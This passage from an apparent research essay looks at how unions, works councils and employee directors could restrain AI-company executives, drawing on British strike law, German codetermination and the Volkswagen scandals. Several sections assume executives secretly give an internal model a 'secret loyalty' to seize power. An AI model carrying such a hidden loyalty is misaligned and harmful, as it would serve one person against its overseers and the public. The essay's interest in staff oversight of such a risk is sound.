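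DeepMind relies on this limit. In May it refused the request, describing it as one about pay, hours and holiday, and according to Steinhorn it still maintains that staff may not negotiate over contracts and technologies. The CAC cannot impose bargaining over those subjects, but an employer and a union may agree to bargain over anything, so Google is choosing not to discuss them. The unions' main hope is presumably that a strong vote, together with the threat of losing researchers, will change that choice.

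A right to refuse is also outside pay, hours and holidays, but the law already protects a few kinds of refusal. British employees do not have to obey an unlawful order. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), a driver won an unfair dismissal case after objecting to false entries in his employer's fuel records. In a 1999 case, a chef had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that the law protecting employees who respond to serious and imminent danger covers danger to the public as well as to colleagues.

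An engineer who refused to give a model a secret loyalty could argue that the instruction was unlawful or that the danger was imminent, but no statute clearly forbids secret loyalties, and the harm might be years away. Someone who refused because of a sincere philosophical belief, such as pacifism, might have a discrimination claim, but a colleague who simply distrusts the chief executive would not. A contractual right to refuse would spare all of them from having to prove their case to a tribunal after losing their jobs.

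The DeepMind campaign is also some evidence that staff bodies care about more than their members' own interests. People at DeepMind are well paid, and Steinhorn notes that the company has had no layoffs in years. They organised mainly over harm to people in Gaza and elsewhere. One member joined because AI strengthens authoritarian governments, including, in that member's view, the American one. A current DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic are becoming more open to organising. Some of them worry especially about corporate governance that would centralise power, which is much closer to the fear of an insider power grab than the DeepMind staff's main concern is.

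Google could object that several hundred engineers in London have no mandate to decide what an elected American government may buy. This is a decent argument against a staff veto over defence contracts. It is weaker against letting individuals refuse the work, since Google could assign it to somebody else, and it doesn't apply to staff stopping an executive from misusing a model for personal power.

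### Striking over a military contract

A British union can call a strike even if the employer does not recognise it. It needs legal immunity, because strikers break their employment contracts and the employer could otherwise sue the union for inducing the breach. The immunity covers only trade disputes, which are disputes between workers and their own employer that relate wholly or mainly to listed employment matters, including terms and conditions, dismissal, discipline, the allocation of work and union recognition. The Employment Rights Act relaxed the rules for strike ballots from February 2026, as Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* describes, but it did not widen the definition of a trade dispute.

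A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract would probably not count as a trade dispute. The closest precedent is *BBC v Hearn* (1977), in which a broadcasting union opposed to apartheid threatened to stop the BBC transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute and granted an injunction. Lord Denning suggested the result might have been different if the union had first asked for a contractual term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

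That suggestion closely resembles the right of refusal that DeepMind's staff want, so they might present a strike as a dispute over their terms of employment. Later law makes that argument risky. In a 1982 shipping case, Lord Cross said in the House of Lords that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms by demanding that the employer write the union's wishes into the contract. The same year, Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute, which must now relate "wholly or mainly" to employment matters. Previously, a connection to them was enough.

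Courts also look at what a union has said about its aims. In 1983 telephone engineers refused to connect a private competitor, Mercury, to British Telecom's network. They feared for their jobs, but the Court of Appeal found that they were mainly campaigning against the government's policy of opening up the market. Google's lawyers would have many similar statements to cite, including the CWU's public attacks on "military-industrial contracts".

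The unions have safer options. They could strike over Google's refusal to recognise them, since recognition is on the list of lawful grounds for a strike. They could also defend people who refuse work. Suppose ten engineers decline to work on a suspicious training run and Google suspends them. Their colleagues could ballot for a strike over the suspensions, because discipline is also on the list. The union would have to win the ballot and then give Google at least ten days' notice, so the strike would start weeks after the refusal, and executives could use those weeks to finish the training run. Even so, the engineers would know in advance that other people might back them.

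### Research strikes

The campaign has proposed "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Nolan's report gives no details, but participants would presumably carry on with their other work. This could slow work on the products Google most wants to sell while costing staff less than a full walkout.

British law treats this as industrial action short of a strike. If a union holds a proper ballot on such action, and the action furthers a trade dispute, dismissing people for taking part is automatically unfair. American law, by contrast, allows employers to fire workers for a partial strike. The British protection used to expire after 12 weeks, but since February 2026 it has lasted as long as the action does.

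The risk to pay is greater. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a housing officer in London joined a boycott of councillors' enquiries for about five weeks but did the rest of his job. Answering the enquiries would have taken him only a few hours. The council had warned staff that it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal allowed it to withhold all of his pay for the period. Google could do the same to researchers who refused to work on Gemini, even if they worked full days on something else.

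A research strike against a military contract might also fail to qualify as a trade dispute, in which case the participants could lose their protection against dismissal. Union members who start a research strike without the union's authority are in a worse position, because this counts as unofficial action, and people dismissed during unofficial action generally cannot claim unfair dismissal.

It is hard to judge how much damage a research strike would do. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned this year, told Steinhorn that AI systems need people to maintain them continuously and that the companies "cannot afford strikes". But Computer Weekly notes that DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, and Google could move urgent work to them. AI agents can also do more of the work each year. Some organisers say this is why they want a union now, before management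 decides it can automate researchers' jobs too.

### The lifelong non-disparagement clause

Staff who cannot lawfully strike over a contract can still criticise it, but Google's employment terms discouraged DeepMind's researchers from doing so even after they left. Liguori, who had taken part in the union drive, stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She formally resigned on 20 October, then made public a clause in her employment contract that barred her for life from expressing negative opinions about the company. She had been ready for dismissal, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the prospect of Google suing her was different.

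Google first dropped the restriction for new employees but left existing contracts unchanged, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In the same week, an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. By December the company was considering amending existing contracts, Steinhorn reports. Until it does, former employees have only the executive's assurance, which is weaker than a contract change and does not protect current staff.

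The clause could not lawfully block every disclosure, because British whistleblowing law overrides any agreement that would prevent a worker from properly reporting a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A report to a regulator qualifies for protection more easily than one to a newspaper. But a military contract may be legal, in which case an employee who merely thinks it wrong has little protection under this law.

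Liguori won this concession within about three weeks of resigning, while six months of union talks had failed to produce recognition. The concession was small compared with giving up a military contract, though it could matter a lot to the next person who wants to warn the public. The bad publicity also seems to have helped the campaign. Employees told Steinhorn that management has since been "timid" about opposing the union.

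### What recognition would let staff learn or block

A recognised union has a right to the information it needs for bargaining. If the employer withholds it, the union can ask the CAC for a disclosure order (Lewis Silkin, 2026). At DeepMind this would cover figures on salaries and working hours, but not the instructions executives give to an internal model. Even if Google agreed to bargain over military work, the law exempts information that would harm national security if disclosed and information the company received in confidence. Most of a classified contract would be exempt on one of these grounds.

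The employer must also consult a recognised union about collective redundancies and, if the union asks, about health and safety, training and (since October 2026) equality. The duty on redundancies could matter in a power grab that begins with a model replacing a company's senior engineers. If Google planned to make at least 20 people at DeepMind redundant within 90 days, it would have to tell the union why and consult it before any dismissal took effect. The union would then know that people were leaving a sensitive part of the company. But if Google moved the engineers to other projects, as a company short of talent might, it would have no such duty.

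Staff might learn more through a little-used right that does not depend on recognition. Under regulations from 2004, 2% of a company's employees can ask for a formal arrangement for information and consultation. Google has just over 7,000 employees in Britain, so about 140 would need to ask. If the two sides fail to agree on terms, the default terms require the employer to inform elected representatives about the probable development of its activities, which covers much more than pay and hours. The employer can bind the representatives to secrecy and withhold anything whose disclosure would seriously harm the business. Google says it already works with internal employee representative groups, and an existing agreement can make a new request harder.

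Neither recognition nor these regulations would let staff block a project. Google could grant them that power voluntarily, for instance by giving an ethics body a veto, but British law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not legally binding unless a written clause makes it so. Executives could therefore break such a promise and risk only a strike and bad publicity. A right to refuse is more secure because Google could write it into each employee's contract, and an engineer could then enforce it in court without the union's help.

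## German codetermination: employee seats on the board and works councils

German law gives staff some of the powers that DeepMind's employees are trying to negotiate. Employees of larger companies elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the company's leaders. In any workplace with at least five employees, staff can also elect a works council, which deals mainly with working conditions. A company can have either arrangement without the other. Works councils cover about 40% of German workers, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026).

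### Seats on the supervisory board

The *Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz* (One-Third Participation Act, 2004) normally requires a company with more than 500 employees to give staff a third of the seats on its supervisory board. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) requires half the seats when a company has more than 2,000 employees. Boards under the 1976 act have 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce.

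On a board of 20, shareholders choose ten members and staff choose ten. Three of the staff's ten represent unions, and the other seven must work for the company. One of those seven seats is reserved for the "executive staff", the senior managers below the managing board, who nominate the candidates. Because a senior manager's career depends on the managing board, this member may well side with the shareholders in a conflict, in which case the staff lose the vote 11 to 9.

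Even if all ten staff members vote together, they cannot block a decision. Suppose a German AI company requires its supervisory board's approval before anyone gets unmonitored access to its strongest model. The chief executive asks for such access, and the ten shareholder members vote in favour while the ten staff members vote against. The motion fails, but the board can hold a second vote on the same subject. If that is also tied, the chair gets a casting vote. The chair uses it, and the motion passes by 11 to 10.

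The shareholders' side can always secure the chair. The board first tries to elect a chair by a two-thirds majority of its seats. If that fails, the shareholder members choose the chair and the staff members choose the vice-chair, who never has a casting vote. About 30 coal, iron and steel companies follow an older law with real parity, in which a neutral member breaks ties, so staff there need to persuade only that member.

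Appointing or dismissing a member of the managing board takes up to three rounds of voting. The table shows how many members each side would have to win over from the other on a supervisory board of 20, if its own ten members agree.

| Vote | Votes needed | Staff side needs | Shareholder side needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 of 20 | 4 shareholder members | 4 staff members |
| Second, after a committee of four has had up to a month to make a proposal | 11 of 20 | 1 shareholder member | 1 staff member |
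| Third, in which the chair has two votes | 11 | 1 shareholder member | Nobody |

A united staff side could therefore remove a chief executive with the help of a single shareholder member. In an ordinary American company, removal would require a majority of directors elected by the shareholders. The month's delay could hurt, though, because the chief executive would normally stay in office during it. A German stock corporation also needs a serious reason, such as a gross breach of duty, to dismiss a member of its managing board early. Secretly training a model to obey the chief executive would surely qualify if the board could prove it.

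### What the board can ask and forbid

The supervisory board cannot order the managing board to train a model differently, but under the German Stock Corporation Act it sets the managing board's pay, inspects the company's books and receives regular reports. The board or any single member can also demand a report on any of the company's affairs at any time, although a report demanded by one member goes to the whole board. An employee director who had heard a rumour about the internal model could ask in writing who may change its instructions, and the managing board would have to answer. Lying to the supervisory board is a crime and would be good grounds for dismissal.

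The company must also keep a list of transactions that need the supervisory board's consent. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, mention that many companies list investments above a certain size. A large training run would probably cost enough to reach such a threshold. A change to the model spec or an unusual instruction to an internal model costs almost nothing, so the board would see it only if it was specifically listed. Adding an item takes an ordinary majority, so the shareholders' side can refuse. If the supervisory board refuses consent to a listed transaction, the managing board can ask the shareholders' meeting to approve it by three quarters of the votes cast.

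According to Jäger and colleagues, most supervisory board votes are unanimous, but the voting record doesn't show why. Shareholder members may settle disagreements beforehand to avoid an open split, which would give staff more influence than their votes alone would. Or the staff members may go along with management most of the time.

Employee directors are fairly safe from the executives they monitor. The managing board cannot remove them from the supervisory board, and the 1976 Act forbids disadvantaging them at work because of the role, including in promotion. But a director who holds one of the employee seats loses it on leaving the company, and the seat alone gives no special protection against dismissal. Most employee directors also sit on the works council, whose members have much stronger protection.

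### What the works council controls

Under the Works Constitution Act, the works council's strongest right over technology is that the employer needs its consent to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any system that can monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. This covers much modern software, and would normally include an AI coding assistant that records what each engineer asks. In 2024 Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop the use of ChatGPT at a company where staff used their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed.

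If the works council and the employer cannot agree on a monitoring system, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose an independent chair together. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair votes only to break a tie, and the committee's decision binds the employer. In this respect the works council is stronger than the employees' half of the supervisory board, where a chair chosen by the shareholders breaks ties.

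This right could help or hinder a power grab. Records of who used an internal model, and for what, would be among the best evidence of an abuse. A works council could bargain for records that nobody can alter and that an independent person reads. It could instead insist that the company delete them after a few days to protect engineers' privacy, which works councils more often want. Members of the managing board are not employees under the Act, and the council does not represent executive staff either, so the company could log its leaders' use of the model without asking the council, but the council probably could not force it to.

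The employer must also tell the works council about planned working procedures "including the use of artificial intelligence", provide the documents, and consult it early enough for its objections to influence the plan. When the council has to assess AI, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the council does not have to prove that it needs one, though it must still agree on the details with the employer. An expert could help staff who, like OpenAI's engineers in 2026, see something strange but are slow to understand it.

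In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, the works council appoints an economic committee of three to seven employees, which meets the employer every month. Management must inform it about matters such as investment, production plans, new working methods and changes to the company's organisation or objectives. A list of the models that an AI company intends to train arguably belongs under production plans. Management can withhold documents if sharing them would endanger trade secrets, and it would probably claim this about training data and model instructions. The conciliation committee can settle disputes about whether management gave enough information. Works council members and their experts must keep the company's trade secrets confidential, so the information would usually reach a few people and not the whole staff.

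### From working conditions to the model itself

In the first section's scenario of a secret loyalty, the works council's rights would apply early. The plan to replace the senior engineers with a model would change how staff work, so the company would have to inform and consult the council. If the plan threatened a large part of the workforce, the company would also have to negotiate over how to carry it out, and the council could take a disagreement to the conciliation committee. That would delay the plan, perhaps by months. The committee can impose compensation for the engineers but cannot forbid the change, and in a company less than four years old it usually cannot impose compensation either.

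Once the model was in place, the order to create the secret loyalty would not come before the works council. The council has rights only where a decision affects employees, and an instruction from the chief executive to a model need not affect any employee's work. For the same reason, the council has no say over which customers may use a model or for what purposes. It cannot call a strike, and the Act forbids it to interfere in management on its own initiative.

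The council's more routine powers over staffing may be more useful. In a company with more than 20 employees, management needs the council's consent to transfer an employee to a different area of work for more than a month. Suppose a safety researcher keeps asking about a training run and management wants to move the researcher to another team. The council has a week to refuse, and it may do so if the move harms the researcher without a good operational or personal reason. Management can make an urgent transfer at once, but if the council disputes the urgency, management must go to the labour court within three days. Firing the researcher would be harder, because a dismissal is void unless management first gives the council its reasons and hears the council's view. If the council objects on one of the grounds in the Act and the researcher sues, the researcher can normally stay in the job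 until the case ends. Executives who tried to remove troublesome employees from a sensitive team would therefore leave a written record with the elected council.

### What researchers have measured

Supporters and critics of codetermination have mostly argued about wages and investment. Critics in the 1970s predicted that staff with power over the board would take the company's money for themselves and that investors would stay away. Economists have since tested these predictions by comparing companies that gained staff representatives through changes in the law with similar companies that did not.

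Jäger and colleagues studied the effects of a 1994 German reform. Until then, nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to give staff a third of the seats on its supervisory board. The reform abolished this duty for corporations registered from 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones, a compromise politicians reached at the last minute. The economists compared corporations registered in the two years before that date with those registered in the two years after. They made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to check for other differences between older and younger firms.

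Employee directors made no measurable difference to wages. The estimated effects ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the main comparisons ruled out a gain above about 4%. Employee directors did not deter investors either, and companies that had them had 56% to 80% more fixed capital per worker, although these estimates are very imprecise. Fewer than 7% of the younger corporations ever reached 500 employees, so the study mostly covers small firms where employees hold a third of the board seats. The results might differ at a giant company where staff elect half the board.

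Finland chose a weaker form of representation. From 1991, staff in firms with at least 150 employees could negotiate a channel to top management, and most chose an advisory council. If negotiations failed, they could claim a fifth of the seats on a board or management group that the firm chose. Staff on these bodies had no say in choosing, dismissing or paying managers. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms above and below the threshold before and after the change. Labour productivity rose by about 7%. The yearly rate at which workers lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce fell by about two percentage points, or 14%, during a severe recession. Wages rose by about 2%, which was barely distinguishable from chance, and the rate at which people moved to other employers hardly changed.

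Job losses fell even though the staff representatives had no vote on layoffs. They apparently influenced managers by talking to them and sharing information, as the law intended. Executives who want the firm to do well have reasons to listen to such advice. The Finnish result is weak evidence about an insider power grab, because a chief executive who is hiding something from the staff lacks those reasons.

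*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) examines why Norwegian workers earn more in firms with employee directors, using data on workers and firms from 2004 to 2014. People who moved to a firm with employee directors gained about 4% in pay compared with colleagues who moved to a firm without them. Pay was also steadier in firms with employee directors, where wages fell by 0.2% when the value of the firm's output fell by 10%, compared with 0.9% in firms without them.

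Blandhol and colleagues then compared firms just above and below the size at which staff gain the right to board seats. The share of firms with employee directors jumped at that size, but wages did not. Wages also stayed the same after firms first added employee directors. The wage advantage at firms with employee directors disappeared after accounting for firm size and union membership, because larger firms and firms with more union members paid better and were also more likely to have employee directors.

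*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews this literature and adds a comparison of countries before and after major reforms. It finds no effect on the economy as a whole or on the quality of relations between staff and employers. It suggests that the laws give workers little authority, that workers in these countries already have a lot of informal influence, and that unions and collective bargaining may already serve much of the same purpose.

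These results weaken the case that staff directors would ruin an AI company. They are less encouraging about whether such directors would restrain its leaders, especially if the effects are small because the directors lack power. Still, directors who cannot win a pay rise might be able to stop an abuse. Shareholder representatives on the board have reason to resist higher wages, but they might readily join the staff directors against a chief executive who was putting the company at risk.

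### Evidence about misconduct

None of these studies measured misconduct by executives, though a few others come closer. *Codetermination and aggressive reporting* (Chyz, Eulerich and colleagues, 2023) examined whether employee representatives on the boards of listed German companies reduce aggressive tax planning and the manipulation of reported earnings. *Codetermination on the audit committee* looked for effects on audit quality, using 655 yearly observations of listed companies from 2013 to 2017. Both concern conduct that shows up in a company's accounts, which auditors check every year. Even a large benefit there might not carry over to the misuse of an AI model, which need not appear in the accounts.

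Individual scandals show that codetermination does not always prevent serious wrongdoing, but they don't show whether it makes wrongdoing rarer. Siemens paid about $1.4 billion in bribes between 2001 and 2007, according to American investigators, while staff held half the seats on its supervisory board. A police raid exposed the bribery in 2006. Siemens had also secretly paid tens of millions of euros to the head of an employee organisation that ran candidates for the company's works councils and was friendlier to management than the main union. At Volkswagen, employee representatives were even stronger and did not prevent the emissions fraud. But the payments company Wirecard had no employee directors when it collapsed in 2020, after €1.9 billion on its balance sheet turned out not to exist. Shareholder directors failed in all three cases.

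The evidence about what staff representatives want is somewhat better. In a Finnish survey by Harju and colleagues, representatives named avoiding layoffs and keeping employment stable as their main aims. A staff representative on the Siemens board said in 2004 that the aim was to secure the company's long-term future through investment and innovation. These aims could lead a representative to oppose a reckless chief executive, but also to keep quiet about a scandal that might put thousands of people out of work.

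### Proposals for America and for AI companies

Two bills in the US Congress would give employees seats on company boards. The Reward Work Act would let staff elect a third of the directors of listed companies, and the Accountable Capitalism Act would let them elect 40% at companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Neither has become law. A revenue threshold works better for AI companies, because a rule for listed companies would miss any developer that stays private. Under both bills staff would hold a minority of seats on a single board, so the other directors could outvote them without a casting vote. Works councils would need a separate change to American labour law, which bars employers from creating and supporting such bodies.

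AI companies could also adopt employee directors voluntarily. The Brookings essay, written by a venture capitalist, suggests that researchers use their scarcity to demand an elected representative on the board and a body like a works council to advise executives. It asks readers to imagine how a board's discussion about firing a chief executive might have gone with such a representative present. At OpenAI in 2023, when nearly all the staff wanted Altman back, an elected representative would most likely have argued for keeping him. The representative might also have pressed the other directors to explain themselves, which could have led to a better decision whether the board or the staff was right.

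The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on democratic control of technology, proposes in *Shared Code* that AI companies form committees of workers with a say over decisions that management usually makes. These would include testers and support staff as well as elite engineers. *Shared Code* also suggests a council of experts and members of the public, which could hold its own board seat. That would meet the objection that a few thousand well-paid employees have no mandate to speak for everyone else. The organisation itself warns that employees may lack the information to decide well, and that large financial rewards may stop them from acting in the public interest.

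Its main example of employee power is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees' shares ten votes each when it went public in 2021. The Collective Intelligence Project expects this to give the staff control of the board over time. But founders who work at their company are employees too. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company, the rest of the staff own another 10%, and outside investors own 80%, with one vote per share. If every employee's shares instead carry ten votes, the founder goes from 10% of the votes to about 36%, the same as the rest of the staff combined. To restrain the founder, a company would have to exclude the founder's shares from the scheme.

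### Founder control and ways round the German rules

German codetermination limits a founder with a majority of the votes more than American law does. In a large German company, the founder can fill only half the supervisory board, and a chief executive cannot sit on it. But the founder's half provides the chair, who has the casting vote, and the founder can replace its members. The staff members would therefore find it hard to win over the one shareholder member they need to dismiss the founder. They would keep only their access to information, since they would still receive the board's reports and could demand more.

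A founder who wants more control than an ordinary stock corporation allows can set up a partnership limited by shares. One partner runs the business, and outside investors can buy shares without gaining the power to replace that partner. Staff still elect half the supervisory board once the company has more than 2,000 employees, but the 1976 Act's rules on appointing and dismissing leaders do not apply, so employees lose the most important power they would have in a stock corporation. In limited liability companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, the shareholders likewise choose the managers, unless they have agreed otherwise.

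Companies can also escape the thresholds by becoming a European Company, or SE, a legal form that EU law created in 2001. Management and staff negotiate over board seats when the company is set up, and if they fail to agree, the default rules mostly preserve the existing representation. A company that converts with 400 employees and no employee directors can usually grow to 4,000 without adding any. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an SE registered without employees did not have to open negotiations after it acquired subsidiaries with staff.

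Jäger and Schoefer point out that firms do not cluster just below the sizes at which codetermination begins, which suggests that most owners do not find it very costly. That is probably true of the average firm, but the evidence is weaker for the owners who object most, because a firm that has found a legal way around the thresholds has no need to stay small.

A non-profit AI laboratory might be exempt from parts of German codetermination law. The 1976 Act does not apply to companies that directly and mainly pursue scientific, educational or charitable aims. The Works Constitution Act exempts such organisations from its rules on economic committees and from any other rules that conflict with their purpose. A company that sells access to its models would struggle to qualify.

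Another weakness is that the thresholds depend on how many people a company employs, not on how powerful its technology is. Suppose a company has 2,100 employees and staff hold six of the 12 board seats. If it automates enough work to shrink to 1,900 employees, the staff's share falls to a third, or four seats. Below 500 employees, staff would normally have no seats, just when the chief executive needed the fewest people.

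The German rules apply to companies formed in Germany, so they do not cover the parent companies of the largest American developers. Google's German employees could at most gain seats on the board of a German subsidiary, and could not vote for a director of Alphabet, where the decisions about Google's models are made.

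## Volkswagen: strong employee representatives who did not restrain management

Employees have more power at Volkswagen than at almost any other German company, so it is a good test of whether such power restrains executives. Volkswagen has had two large scandals since 2005. In the first, executives secretly paid the head of the works council. In the second, the company cheated on emissions tests for years while employee representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board.

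### Why labour is so strong there

Volkswagen's supervisory board has the usual ten staff members and ten shareholder members, but two of the shareholders' seats belong to Lower Saxony, the state where the company has its headquarters and several of its plants. State politicians want to keep jobs there, so they often vote with the staff. Together the two groups have 12 of the 20 votes, so the chair's casting vote can't defeat them. If the staff member who represents senior managers votes against them, they still have 11 votes, which is enough to dismiss a chief executive in the second round of voting.

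Lower Saxony also holds 20% of the shareholders' votes. The Volkswagen Act, passed in 1960 when the federal government privatised the company, requires more than 80% of the votes for important decisions at the shareholders' meeting, so the state can block them alone. Ordinary company law requires 75%, according to a summary by the state chancellery, the Niedersächsische Staatskanzlei. After the EU's Court of Justice objected to parts of the Act, the German parliament removed the state's statutory right to board seats in 2008, but Volkswagen's articles of association still provide for them.

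The Act's most useful rule for staff is that building or moving a plant requires the consent of two thirds of the supervisory board, or 14 of its 20 members. Even if all ten shareholder members agree, they need four staff votes. If Lower Saxony's two members side with the staff, the other eight shareholder members need six. The Act doesn't mention closing a plant, though a closure that shifts production elsewhere arguably counts as a move.

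The Porsche and Piëch families control just over half of the shareholders' votes. They can't override the staff and the state without a long fight, and executives have usually sought the works council's agreement in advance. openDemocracy notes that some observers call this "co-management" rather than codetermination.

### The payments exposed in 2005

Klaus Volkert, a blacksmith by training, became head of Volkswagen's main works councils in 1990 and also sat on the supervisory board. Under German law a works council post is unpaid, but full-time members keep the salary of their old job, with the raises and promotions that comparable colleagues normally get. From 1991, a commission of two company representatives and two works council members, including Volkert, set this pay at Volkswagen. His pay more than doubled, to almost €200,000 in 1993, according to Germany's Federal Court of Justice,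 BGH (2009).

In 1993 Volkswagen was close to collapse, and 30,000 layoffs seemed unavoidable. Peter Hartz, a new head of personnel whom Volkert had recommended, prevented them with a four-day week at lower pay. Codetermination worked here as its supporters hope it will. A year later Volkert complained that some newly hired managers earned far more than he and other executives did. Hartz then arranged a secret yearly bonus for him, bypassing the pay commission. Hartz wanted to keep Volkert's goodwill, which he thought would benefit the company.

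Klaus-Joachim Gebauer, the personnel manager who organised the works councils' trips, had instructions from Hartz to treat the council's leaders generously. He paid for prostitutes, jewellery, holidays and tailored suits, and handed out cash in sums of up to €10,000. The money moved in three ways:

| Payment | Sum | How the company's controls missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven bonuses to Volkert, 1994 to 2004 | €1.95 million before tax | The executive payroll office paid them and gave Volkert no payslips |
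| Nineteen invoices for work that Volkert's Brazilian partner never did, 2000 to 2004 | Almost €400,000 | Volkert addressed them to Hartz personally, and Hartz approved them |
| Gebauer's expense claims, 2001 to 2005 | About €1.2 million | Gebauer wrote his own receipts, for spending "in the business interest" of the works council's committee |

Volkswagen first paid the invoices into an account in Brazil. Later the money went to a German savings bank, where Gebauer withdrew it in cash for Volkert.

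In June 1997, two employees told Gebauer that the trips cost too much and that nobody could follow his receipts. Hartz replaced one of them that autumn and told the successor not to check the claims. An employee who loses a task in this way would normally ask the works council for help, but here the council's chair was the main beneficiary of the spending. The spending fell only in 2004, after the chief executive heard that Gebauer had misbehaved while drunk in a Berlin hotel and asked Hartz to look into it. Hartz brought back the rule requiring a second signature, and travel spending dropped by 85%.

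The affair became public in June 2005, according to The Local's *Former VW execs charged in corruption case* (2008). Hartz confessed and received a two-year suspended sentence and a €576,000 fine. Volkert was sentenced to two years and nine months in prison, and Gebauer received a one-year suspended sentence. The Irish Times' *VW worker in bribery case jailed* reports that Hartz said none of his superiors knew how far his office had gone, and that Ferdinand Piëch, chief executive for most of the period, testified that he had not known. Volkert told Der Spiegel that he found this hard to imagine.

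It's less clear what the money bought. The courts found that the bonuses did not influence Volkert's work on the council and that neither he nor Hartz wanted him to betray the staff. But a court can only examine decisions that somebody made, so it can't identify the questions Volkert might have asked without the bonuses. As a member of the supervisory board, he was supposed to monitor Hartz, who was secretly paying him an average of about €177,000 a year. Volkert could hardly have asked for an investigation of the personnel department without risking exposure.

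Favouring a works council member is a crime, but prosecutors can act only if the employer, the works council or a union files a complaint. A commentary printed with the regional court's judgment on Hartz, LG Braunschweig's *Untreue durch Zahlung einer gesetzlich nicht vorgesehenen Vergütung an Betriebsratsmitglieder* (2008), points out that all three are typically involved in such arrangements. Volkswagen did file a complaint in 2005, but the wrong company officers had signed it, so the federal court struck out the convictions for this offence. The convictions for breach of trust, meaning misuse of the company's money, remained.

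Like Volkswagen, Siemens used hidden money, which went to a management-friendly employee organisation. In the Siemens case, BGH (2010) ruled that an employer commits a crime if it covertly funds a list of works council candidates so that they can campaign more effectively.

### The later dispute over works council pay

Volkswagen kept its pay commission after the scandal. Between 2011 and 2016 the company paid four full-time works council members far more than comparable colleagues, which cost it over €4.5 million, according to BGH (2023). Bernd Osterloh, who succeeded Volkert and had once worked on the assembly line, earned up to €17,000 a month plus yearly "voluntary" bonuses of up to €560,000. The payments went through official channels, and advisers had assured the managers who approved them that the payments were legal.

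Prosecutors charged four of those managers with breach of trust but did not charge Osterloh or the other recipients in that case. The managers argued that Osterloh had negotiated with executives as an equal and could have had a senior career himself. The regional court acquitted them in 2021 because they had believed they were acting lawfully.

On 10 January 2023 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals and ordered a new trial. It held that overpaying a works council member can be a criminal breach of trust even if the money improves cooperation. The member's pay should be compared with that of colleagues who did similar work and had similar qualifications when the member took office, not with what the member might have earned as an executive. The court did not find the managers guilty, because the lower court had not explained how Volkswagen set salaries and bonuses. The law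 firm Freshfields (2023) warned that legal opinions companies commission to protect themselves will generally not help them in such cases.

Volkswagen then cut the pay of some works council members, and several of them sued. Companies and unions both wanted clearer rules. In June 2024 Volkswagen called on parliament to pass a pending bill soon, according to its entry in the federal lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Behebung der Rechtsunsicherheiten bzgl. der Vergütung von Betriebsratsmitgliedern*, 2024). The bill became law the next month. It confirms that a member's pay should be compared with that of similar colleagues, but also lets a member receive the pay of a higher post if they meet its requirements. The employer and the works council may agree on a procedure for choosing these colleagues, and courts then check the result only for gross errors.

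The new law reduces the risk that an honest manager is prosecuted for a reasonable pay decision. It does less to protect the works council's independence, because the company and the representatives still settle the representatives' pay between them. An executive who can raise that pay, or cut it after a change in legal advice, has some influence over the representatives. This problem would be bigger at AI companies, where executives often decide who gets new grants of shares. Executives would find it harder to buy or punish a staff representative if someone else set the representative's pay and shares, using a published formula fixed before the representative took office.

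### What the board knew about the diesel fraud

From 2007 to 2015 Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software that it installed in at least 11 million vehicles. The software cut emissions during the tests, but on the road some cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators made the fraud public in September 2015. Olaf Lies, who then represented Lower Saxony on the supervisory board, told the BBC that the board had found out only shortly before the media did.

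In May 2014 American researchers published road tests in which one diesel car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. The study did not name the make, but the car was a Volkswagen, and the company's engineers were soon dealing with regulators' questions about it. Any member of the supervisory board could then have demanded a written report on the subject, but there is no public evidence that the employee members did.

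One disputed claim contradicts the board's account. German newspapers reported in 2017 that Piëch, who chaired the board until April 2015, had told prosecutors that he received a warning in early 2015 and passed it on to four members of the board's steering committee, including Osterloh. All four denied it, and no court has confirmed Piëch's story.

In April 2015 Piëch tried to remove Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, because he was unhappy with the company's performance. The works council, Lower Saxony and part of Piëch's own family backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. Five months before the fraud came out, Hartwich (2015) wrote in *Germany's corporate governance problem* that the company's results were impressive and that its ownership and codetermination had thwarted Piëch. The staff side had the power to decide who ran Volkswagen, and used it to keep a chief executive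 it liked.

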